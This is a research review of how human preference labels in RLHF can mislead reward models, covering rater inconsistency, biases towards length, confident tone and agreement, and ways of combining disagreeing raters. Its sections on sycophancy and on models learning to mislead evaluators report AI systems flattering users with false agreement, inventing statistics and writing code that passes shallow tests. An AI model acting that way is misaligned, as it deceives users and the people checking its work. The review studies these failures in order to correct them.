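AI judges can be reliable without being valid. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two AI judges gave exactly the same verdict on 82% of comparisons, compared with 44% for two people, yet each AI judge matched a person's verdict only about 64% of the time. The AI judges may be better at the task, or they may share habits that people don't have, and their agreement with each other doesn't show which. *The Coin Flip Judge?* distinguishes random instability in AI judges from systematic bias, such as a preference for whichever answer comes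 first. Repeated trials average out the instability, but the bias can still decide the majority verdict after many trials.

### Do raters have preferences to report?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out whether labels are valid before they work on better ways to combine them. The argument goes like this:

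1. RLHF assumes that raters have preferences about completions, that the task records those preferences, and that combining many labels recovers the truth when raters disagree. Other critics have mostly attacked the assumption about combining labels. Ghafouri and colleagues attack the other two.
2. People answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave what looked like random answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.
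3. People also build preferences on the spot out of whatever catches their attention. They choose differently when a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when it has a "10% mortality rate", and they may choose A over B but then give B the higher score. These are constructed preferences. They carry some information, but it may not hold in another context.
4. Raters may understand the criteria differently. "Helpful" can mean informative to one person, comforting to another and practical to a third. Each of them can be perfectly consistent.
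5. A single label looks the same in all these cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to ask again at another time, in other words or in another order.

The psychology has decades of research behind it. The case for applying findings from political surveys to choices between two texts on a screen is weaker, because the rater has something concrete to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one completion is clearly better. They expect trouble mainly with ambiguous questions and questions about values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or a request is harmful.

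The researchers looked for evidence in two existing datasets. One of them, PRISM, contains people's scores for AI responses. In 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, each pair scored by the same person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. The rate was 55% in a robustness check on a much larger pool of pairs, so it depends heavily on which pairs the researchers count.

In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, the completion and the model were identical. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion or carelessness and 1 as a real but unsettled view. One person scored a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

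These 44 cases are in the sample because they were inconsistent, so they can't show what share of all ratings are non-attitudes. PRISM's raters also scored turns within whole conversations, so a low score for a polite reply may reflect what the model had written earlier.

PluriHarms, the other dataset, contains 100 people's judgments of how harmful various prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. The researchers treat this as a preference constructed from surface wording,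 but the rater may have known too little about reactors to realize that the requests were equivalent.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent raters change the result of a majority vote. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each person, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected in a random set of that person's scores. The more consistent raters, those with below-median ratios, rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did. They then simulated votes by panels of five, with 50 as the dividing line between harmful and harmless. Removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts.

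Random inconsistency would not push harm ratings in one direction. But this test can count raters as inconsistent for responding to real differences between prompts. Prompts about animal abuse range from mild to horrific, and a rater whose scores reflect that range counts as less consistent than one who gives them all 95. Strict raters may therefore look consistent partly because their scores bunch near the top of the scale.

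Any change in who sits on a panel of five will also flip some close votes. According to the paper's appendix, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent raters voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent ones did. The choice of raters affects which prompts count as harmful, but the test does not show that the raters who stayed were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

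Another limitation of PRISM and PluriHarms is that they used scores rather than comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues found that absolute scores are hard to give consistently, so the rates may overstate the problem for ordinary preference labels.

A company can cheaply measure how often its raters contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% of a 10,000-item task at $0.50 an item adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Hiring more selectively probably wouldn't replace this check, because demographic, political and psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent people were.

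### Swapped choices

Wu ran an experiment closer to ordinary rating work. Participants read two AI responses, picked the better one and then explained their choice on a new page. On four trials per person, the page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

In one trial, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a response about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The next page showed the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

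The result casts doubt on the written reasons that some developers collect, since people can sincerely explain choices they never made. It is weaker evidence against the choices themselves. The participants could no longer see the two responses side by side, so they may have forgotten a good reason they had at the time. Some of their explanations matched the response they had originally picked. In a normal labeling task, nobody swaps the responses, and the label records the rater's original choice.

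### The rater's state of mind

All these problems could affect each rater separately, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe one that could affect many raters in the same way. They hypothesize that stressful or distressing work changes what raters prefer over time. They call the lasting change in a rater's condition a rater state shift. When it affects a recorded choice, the label contains a rater state confound. When raters who work under similar conditions share such confounds, the result is correlated rater state bias. They predict, for example, that people who have read a lot of disturbing material will increasingly favor completions that offer immediate and unconditional comfort.

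A small shift shared by raters can have a large effect. If raters give a fraction f of labels in the altered state, and that state changes their chance of choosing a completion by δ, the completion's overall win rate changes by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, a completion that would have won 50% of comparisons wins 53%, which raises its score by 0.12 relative to the alternative.

Reinforcement learning can then magnify the difference. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of the favored completion by e^(0.12/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

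Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not reduce the shift, and it adds less information than the same number of independent labels would. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide as much information as about 48 independent raters.

Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis on preference data. The numbers above are illustrations, and the evidence that such work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot study with 200 prompts and three versions of an open model, but it would check only whether their measures of comforting language work. A direct test would need records of what each rater had read and when, which companies do not publish. The hypothesis would lose support if raters' choices stayed stable over time after researchers accounted for changes in topics,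 models and instructions.

### Which errors average out

A reward model can learn which completion raters prefer even if some labels are wrong, because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of labels. Suppose that 90% of raters would prefer completion A, but 20% of labels flip at random. A would then be preferred in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of labels. The reward model would still score A higher, but the gap between the two completions' scores would shrink from 2.2 to 1.0.

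Wu found much the same when flipping labels in Bai and colleagues' data. With 10% of labels flipped at random, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected completions was more sensitive to wrong labels, halving at 16% in a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% in one with 2 billion.

When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the reward signal almost disappeared, while flipping the clearest 30% left it largely intact. People make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but even raters who guess will get about half of those pairs right, so flipping all of them adds much more error than ordinary noise does.

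Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on, so they had evidently learned more than the quirks of individual raters.

Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the workers did, even though it was trained on the workers' judgments. It also scored 86% on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, on which another research team had reported a human average of 75%. Both results would be expected if training filters out individual mistakes.

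But a test on other raters can't detect an error that those raters share. InstructGPT's five groups came from the same vendors and worked under the same instructions. If all of them favored confident answers, a reward model that had learned to do the same would predict their choices better. The 86% score came from a test that didn't rely on agreement with other raters, and the worst mistakes that Bai and colleagues' reward model made on it do suggest a shared error. In three cases the model was confidently wrong, and each time it scored a polished but misleading response above an honest admission of ignorance. When a user asked how American presidential elections work, it scored an explanation with the wrong number of electors far above "I'm sorry but I don't know the answer."

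Non-attitudes average out if they are random. They waste money and shrink the gaps between scores, but they don't favor any particular kind of completion. Preferences constructed from the order or wording of the items average out only if the developer varies both. A shift in mood that many raters share does not average out.

Different interpretations of "helpful" don't average out. If 60% of raters take the word to mean informative and 40% take it to mean comforting, the reward model learns a blend of the two, and collecting more labels only makes the estimate of that blend more precise. Showing raters the same items twice would not reveal the problem, because each rater would give the same answer both times. The developer would have to ask the raters what they thought the word meant.

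## Features that mislead raters

Raters may choose a completion because it is longer, sounds more confident or agrees with the user, even when these features do not make it better. This produces systematic errors, which push ratings in the same direction and so do not cancel out over many labels as random errors do.

Suppose a confident tone leads 55% of raters to pick the worse of two completions. A majority of five raters will then pick the worse one 59% of the time, and a majority of 101 raters will pick it about 84% of the time.

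Raters are sometimes right to prefer a longer or warmer answer. The longer answer may have detail the user wants, and the warmer one may suit a user who is upset. The preference is a mistake if the extra length is padding, or if the warm tone distracted the rater from a false claim they would otherwise have minded.

### Length

Models often write longer answers after RLHF. To find out why, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu et al., 2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. Only one, WebGPT, has labels from human raters, who compared answers to open-ended questions.

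In one study, raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time, which could easily reflect a reasonable preference for more information. The reward model trained on their choices relied on length much more heavily. When it scored eight answers to the same question, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72. It predicted the raters' choices 61.5% of the time, only about six points better than always picking the longer answer. After reinforcement learning, the average answer had grown from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained.

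The reward model probably exaggerated the raters' preference for longer answers because length is easy to learn. It scored the two answers in most pairs almost equally, even after several passes through the data. Where the scores differed widely, the longer answer usually scored higher, whether or not the raters had preferred it.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. Any preference for length among the judges can't fully explain this result, because the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time, although it was longer on average than the answers from the model trained on length. The researchers suspect that the training also made answers more descriptive, so some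 of the improvement may have been real.

### From a slight preference to a long-winded model

Suppose a model can answer a question equally well in 100, 150, 200 or 250 tokens, and raters comparing answers of neighboring lengths pick the longer one 55.7% of the time, as in the WebGPT data.

1. The reward model learns from thousands of these choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55.7% win rate means a gap in score of log(0.557 / 0.443) = 0.23, so every extra 50 tokens adds 0.23 to the score.
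2. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning multiplies each version's probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, every extra 50 tokens multiplies the probability by 9.9 before rescaling.

| Length | Score | Share of answers before | Share of answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0 | 70% | 2% |
| 150 tokens | 0.23 | 20% | 7% |
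| 200 tokens | 0.46 | 8% | 26% |
| 250 tokens | 0.69 | 2% | 65% |

The average answer grows from 121 tokens to 227, and the average score rises by 0.48, although no answer has improved. If β is 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, 99% of answers have 250 tokens.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove more generally that, under light optimization, a feature becomes more common if completions with it score higher on average than completions without it. Under heavy optimization, a few completions with extremely high scores can outweigh the averages. The same logic applies when a developer skips reinforcement learning and uses the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of many completions.

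### Correcting for length

One remedy is to subtract a length penalty from the score. In the example, subtracting 0.23 for every extra 50 tokens restores the original mix of answers. Subtracting 0.30 makes the model terse, with 85% of its answers at 100 tokens. The right penalty depends on how much of the raters' preference is for useful detail and how much is for padding, and the labels alone aren't enough to determine this.

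Penalizing length directly worked poorly for Singhal and colleagues, and on two of the three datasets training failed to raise the reward at all. They also tried balancing the data by discarding pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT this removed the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing worked much better on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the labels came from users' upvotes. Answers became shorter than the original model's, and AI judges preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time.

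The most promising result on WebGPT came from adding artificial pairs, in which a rejected answer to the right question was labeled better than a chosen answer to a different question. Training on these pairs made the reward model weigh relevance more heavily. The correlation with length fell to 0.35, and accuracy rose slightly, to 62.5%. Answers averaged 139 tokens instead of 230, yet AI judges rated them about as good. The models were small and are now old, so these figures may not hold for current ones, but they suggest that training a reward model on a better signal can work better than penalizing length.

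### Formatting

Headings, bullet points and bold type are harder to assess, because good formatting makes an answer easier to use. Formatted answers also tend to be longer, so their win rate would combine the effects of formatting and length.

A cleaner test is to rewrite an answer so that only one feature changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in reward models, includes instructions for rewriting answers to be vaguer or to use less jargon. For vagueness, a further rewrite makes the answer more precise at about the same length, so that the comparison does not depend on length.

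The same method applies to bullet points. Raters who prefer the bulleted version of a recipe probably find it easier to follow, but if they also prefer the bulleted version of a condolence letter, they are probably rewarding the look of organization. A single penalty on bullet points would treat both cases alike, so a developer would need to test formatting separately for different kinds of request.

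### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave five models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". One group of crowdworkers checked the answers for errors, and another scored their overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then carefully checked about 60 answers in each style themselves. The figures below exclude refusals.

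| Style | Answers in which raters found factual errors | Answers in which researchers found factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, and raters noticed the fewest errors in them. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The percentages have a margin of error of about ten points because the samples were small. The researchers also knew what they were looking for.

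The instructions told raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but raters typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, based on their pay of £0.60 per pair and median earnings of over £13 an hour. They were more alert to visible faults, reporting formatting errors in 3.2% of the ordinary answers, while the researchers found none in their sample.

Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and the overall quality score. Good answers may sound more assertive, so this doesn't prove that tone raised the scores. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, but the models differed in other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

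One inexpensive remedy is to have raters look for specific errors before they judge the whole answer, as InstructGPT's raters did. In Hosking and colleagues' study, raters who did this gave overall scores that were more closely related to the errors they found. However, this doesn't correct for errors that raters miss.

Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with better incentives, but they did not test this. Their own checks show that careful readers can find many more errors, though it is unclear how much of the difference came from expertise and how much from time. Both are expensive. At the median advertised rate of $50 an hour, a ten-minute check costs about $8, whereas Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 for scoring the quality of a pair.

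### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. If raters prefer agreeable completions, RLHF may encourage it.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether raters preferred responses that agreed with the user in the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had released. GPT-4 compared the two responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. The researchers used these features to predict the raters' choices and were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. No single feature changed the chance that raters would choose a response by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user consistently had one of the strongest effects, but raters also favored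 truthful responses.

The researchers then collected 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers read a user's statement of each one and chose between a response that explained why it was wrong and one that defended it. To make the false responses persuasive, they used a reward model to select the best of 4,096 attempts. The workers, who had no internet access, usually preferred the truthful response, but they became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. None of the workers had stated the misconceptions themselves, so the experiment tests whether people recognize a persuasive falsehood, not whether they prefer responses that agree with them.

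The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive falsehood higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It may partly have been rewarding explanation, because it usually scored the truthful response higher when that response also gave reasons. Even then, it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

Later models were still sycophantic. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which users stated a wrong opinion. Models from seven families agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

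### When agreement is right

Agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) had an AI grader judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. On 299 test examples, the grader matched the majority of human judges 92% of the time.

They applied it to three datasets. The first was Bai and colleagues' data from paid workers. The second came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers. The third, Community Alignment, contains choices by people in five countries and was designed to capture different values. In the table, the gap is the percentage of comparisons in which the chosen response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

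| User's claim | Bai and colleagues' data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Paid workers preferred agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, so much of their apparent preference for agreement was probably reasonable. The large gap for contested claims is harder to interpret because agreement can reflect tact or a reluctance to argue. Chatbot Arena users preferred agreement most when the claim was invalid. Training on users' reactions can also make a model sycophantic, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in 2025.

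If most users in a dataset are right, the better answer usually agrees with the user. Even if raters choose reasonably, the reward model may then learn to reward agreement in general, including when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking the proportion of valid to invalid claims in the data and adjusting it before training.

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead. Their method subtracts just enough from the scores of agreeable completions to stop training from making the model more sycophantic, and otherwise changes the result of RLHF as little as possible. It does not remove existing sycophancy. It also requires a reliable way to identify false beliefs, since a penalty on all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. Their analysis also suggests making the model so confident in the facts that it almost never agrees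 with a false claim, which would leave reinforcement learning very little sycophancy to amplify.

Rubrics can also reduce the weight given to agreement with the user, but badly chosen criteria increase it again. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had AI judges turn values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony into grading criteria. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on rubrics that emphasized each value and on matching rubrics that suppressed it. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the emphasizing rubrics than with the suppressing ones. The researchers had picked values likely to increase such agreement; randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. A rubric for empathy could avoid the problem by giving credit for acknowledging the user's feelings but not for endorsing their conclusions.

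### Wrong answers that convince evaluators

A model might also learn to sound right in ways that developers haven't thought to measure. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. For the reading task, 35 contractors had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct, using a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a model's argument. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

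The main measure was the false positive rate:

false positive rate = wrong answers that evaluators accepted / all wrong answers

If evaluators see 100 wrong answers and accept 41 of them, the rate is 41%. The researchers calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the change does not come from a different mix of questions.

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
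|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more of the models' answers after training, but the answers were hardly any more accurate. On the reading task, the trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. One program passed all of an evaluator's tests but failed almost three quarters of the full set. The student evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540), so they had not become careless.

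These conditions partly resemble commercial rating. Many commercial raters are contractors with little time, and they might take the same shortcut as the students, who typically wrote only two or three simple tests per program. But commercial raters usually compare completions rather than approve or reject a single one. InstructGPT's raters could also skip tasks they lacked the expertise to judge, and some of the expert work of 2026 takes hours per task. The reading result applies best to rushed work, because nobody could read the whole passage carefully in three minutes.

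### A flaw in the reading experiment

The training setup was less realistic than the tests with people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found what they consider major bugs. During training, the software cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, which left too little information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model did not receive the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could reward arguments only for sounding good.

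Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They supplied the full passages, used a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. This time, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again gave it incomplete passages, accuracy stayed near chance.

Wen and colleagues defended the limits on what raters could see as realistic for human evaluation. Raters often do lack the time or documents to check an answer, but the paper had not mentioned these limits, and a developer would normally try to avoid them.

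Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming experiment, although they found that about a third of the programming problems were also cut short. People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. But the reading experiment shows what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has the information to tell right from wrong, so it is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

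### Helping raters find errors

Raters with access to tools also need time to use them and some idea of where to look. Hosking and colleagues' raters could search the web and Wen and colleagues' students could run code, yet both groups missed many errors.

A model-written critique can give raters something specific to check. If a critique includes a claim that a program fails when the input list is empty, the rater can run that one case instead of inventing tests. For a written answer, the critique might identify a date or quotation to look up. Wen and colleagues list critiques as one form of help for raters, along with breaking the task into smaller parts, generating test cases and having models debate each other. They note that most research on such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

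A critic can also raise false alarms. Suppose that 25% of completions contain a factual error, and that the critic flags 80% of those but also 20% of the correct ones. It then flags 35 of every 100 completions, 20 with errors and 15 without. A rater who checks every flag examines 35 completions instead of 100 and catches 20 of the 25 with errors. A rater who trusts the critic without checking catches the same 20 but also marks down 15 correct completions. If those 15 are mostly in one style of writing, trusting the critic biases the ratings against that style.

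## Whose preferences the data records

Even raters who make no mistakes judge by their own tastes and values, and other people might choose differently. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group of people, mostly the raters and themselves, rather than to "human values" in general.

### Four groups behind InstructGPT

The raters made the choices. Of the roughly 40 contractors, 19 answered a voluntary, anonymous survey about themselves.

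| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Gender | 50% male, 44% female, 6% nonbinary or other |
| Nationality | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American, about 5% each from seven other countries |
| Ethnicity (more than one allowed) | 53% Southeast Asian, 32% white, 16% Latinx, 11% Black, 5% East Asian |
| Age | 74% under 35, none 65 or over |
| Education | 89% with a university degree |

One person accounts for about five percentage points here, and the half of the team that did not reply may have been different.

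The researchers wrote the instructions, settled borderline cases and hired raters partly for agreeing with them, so the raters' choices also reflect the researchers' views.

OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, which determined what the model learned to do well. For most of the project, people could use the API only if OpenAI picked them from a waitlist. The waitlist began with OpenAI employees, which biased the customer base towards their networks. About 96% of the prompts were in English. Customers' goals may also differ from those of the people who use their products. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants users to spend as much time as possible on its platform.

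Everyone else whom the model affects, such as people who read its text or are described in it, had no part in the process. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that raters, researchers or customers are the right source of preferences. They suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority group, the views of raters from that group might deserve more weight.

### How much groups differ

The makeup of the team matters mainly if people prefer different completions. To find out whether they do, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to 21 models and score the responses. The participants included US and UK samples designed to match the census. They received no guidelines on what makes a response good, and the researchers encouraged them to discuss their values and controversial subjects, where people were most likely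 to disagree.

The models' ranking depended on who judged them. Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this variation is chance, because rankings from 100 randomly chosen people were too noisy to separate the ten best models. People from different groups also tend to raise different subjects, but people's scores differed even on shared questions, such as whether God exists, which seven religious and seven nonreligious participants asked.

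The researchers then simulated a small group choosing one model for everyone. When 100 white Americans chose, the US sample as a whole was slightly better off than when a representative 100 chose, but nonwhite participants were worse off. Participants preferred even the most popular model in the US sample only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) compared 28 models using a much larger sample of 23,404 people in the US and UK. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. InstructGPT's raters could have shown little about this difference, since only one of the 19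 who answered the survey was over 54. But participants in the 2026 study chose their own topics, so part of the age gap may reflect what they asked about. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits participants for studies like this one.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate responses that a model without safety training gave to prompts about gender. All participants rated items from the same pool on five-point scales.

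| Comparison | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|
| Men and women | Men rated responses 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotyped |
| Conservatives and liberals | Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware |
| Black and white participants | Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware |
| Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | The older group rated them 40.6% less helpful |

These percentages come from a type of regression that normally measures changes in the odds of a higher rating. If these are changes in odds, and 50% of women would call a response toxic, about 45% of men would, which is a real but modest difference.

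The differences carried over into training when Ali and colleagues tuned seven small models on each group's ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and its standards may be closer to some groups' than to others'.

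People can also agree that several answers are acceptable, but in a comparison they have to pick one. For *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. In 79% of cases, a majority accepted at least two of the responses. One example is the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963.

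The 79% figure is weaker evidence of cultural division than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one majority-accepted answer. The reasons participants wrote are better evidence, since some reflect distinct local or cultural views.

### One score for people who disagree

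Suppose that 60% of raters slightly prefer completion A and 40% strongly prefer completion B. Perhaps A contains a joke about religion that most people find mildly funny and the rest find insulting. If the labels record only the choice, the Bradley-Terry model gives A the higher score:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

Now suppose that getting the preferred completion is worth 1 point to each person who prefers A and 5 points to each person who prefers B. On average, A provides 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points and B provides 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. B does more good, but the reward model still scores A higher by 0.41. The gap would be the same if the 1 and the 5 were swapped.

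As with length, reinforcement learning can greatly amplify this narrow lead. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, a model that started out equally likely to write either completion would end up writing A 98% of the time.

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. This helps most users a little and may leave poorer students unable to pay for college.

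More labels of the same kind would not fix this. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that two populations whose preferences differ in strength can produce identical win rates, so no method that uses only win rates can reliably tell which completion does more good. Richer data can help. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of rater in the population, provided the developer records who made each choice. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

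Nvidia's weighting counts a strong preference three times as much as a slight one. This would change the gap to ln(0.6 / 1.2) ≈ −0.69 and give B the higher score. But raters may mean different things by "much better", and those who exaggerate gain influence.

### When there are more than two completions

With three or more completions, the reward model may not give the highest score to the one that the majority likes best. For example, it may not score A highest when 55% of raters rank three completions in the order A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A.

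| Completion | Win rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% against B, 55% against C | 55% |
| B | 45% against A, 100% against C | 72.5% |
| C | 45% against A, 0% against B | 22.5% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data and no limits on the scores it can assign, a Bradley-Terry model ranks completions by their average win rate. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. As a result, completion B can get the highest score even when a majority prefers completion A to each alternative.

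The Borda count favors compromises that few people dislike. That may be reasonable here, since 45% of raters put A last. Halpern and colleagues note the usual criticism that the method can reward bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

The result also depends on which completions the company included. Without C, A would score higher than B. Adding several near-copies of one answer can change the scores of the others, even though no rater has changed their mind. Raters could also gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters falsely ranked C above B, B's average would fall to 45% and A would win.

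Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which also discards the size of the majority. Ali and colleagues found that this made training less effective at reducing toxicity, which fell by 0.242 when they kept every rating, 0.229 when they averaged the ratings for each response, and 0.158 when they used the majority rating. Keeping every rating gives the model more examples, but that can't be the whole explanation, because averaging leaves only one rating per response, as a majority vote does. The result shows that disagreement contained useful information about toxicity, but not that the resulting model was fairer to people in the minority.

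### Alternatives to a single winner

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish three goals that a developer might have when people disagree:

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting the range of views that people actually hold.
- **Steerable pluralism** means following a perspective that the user specifies.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as people in some population would, so the model would write A 60% of the time and B 40%.

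A model can achieve one of these and fail at another. It can also match a population overall but be wrong about groups within it. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer A, a model that swaps the two percentages still gets the overall figure of 50% right.

#### Reward models for groups

A developer can train several reward models, each for a group of raters with similar preferences. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learn a mixture of reward models from the comparisons. They then train the language model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst, so that a large group's preferences do not override a small group's.

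People within a group also disagree with each other. Within the gender, political and ethnic groups that Ali and colleagues used for training, agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A model of "what conservatives prefer" would therefore misrepresent many conservatives. Dividing people into smaller groups leaves less data for each one, and Wu and Bodhwani warn that models may then produce differences that don't exist or fall back on stereotypes. Groups that an algorithm finds by itself may not correspond to any real community.

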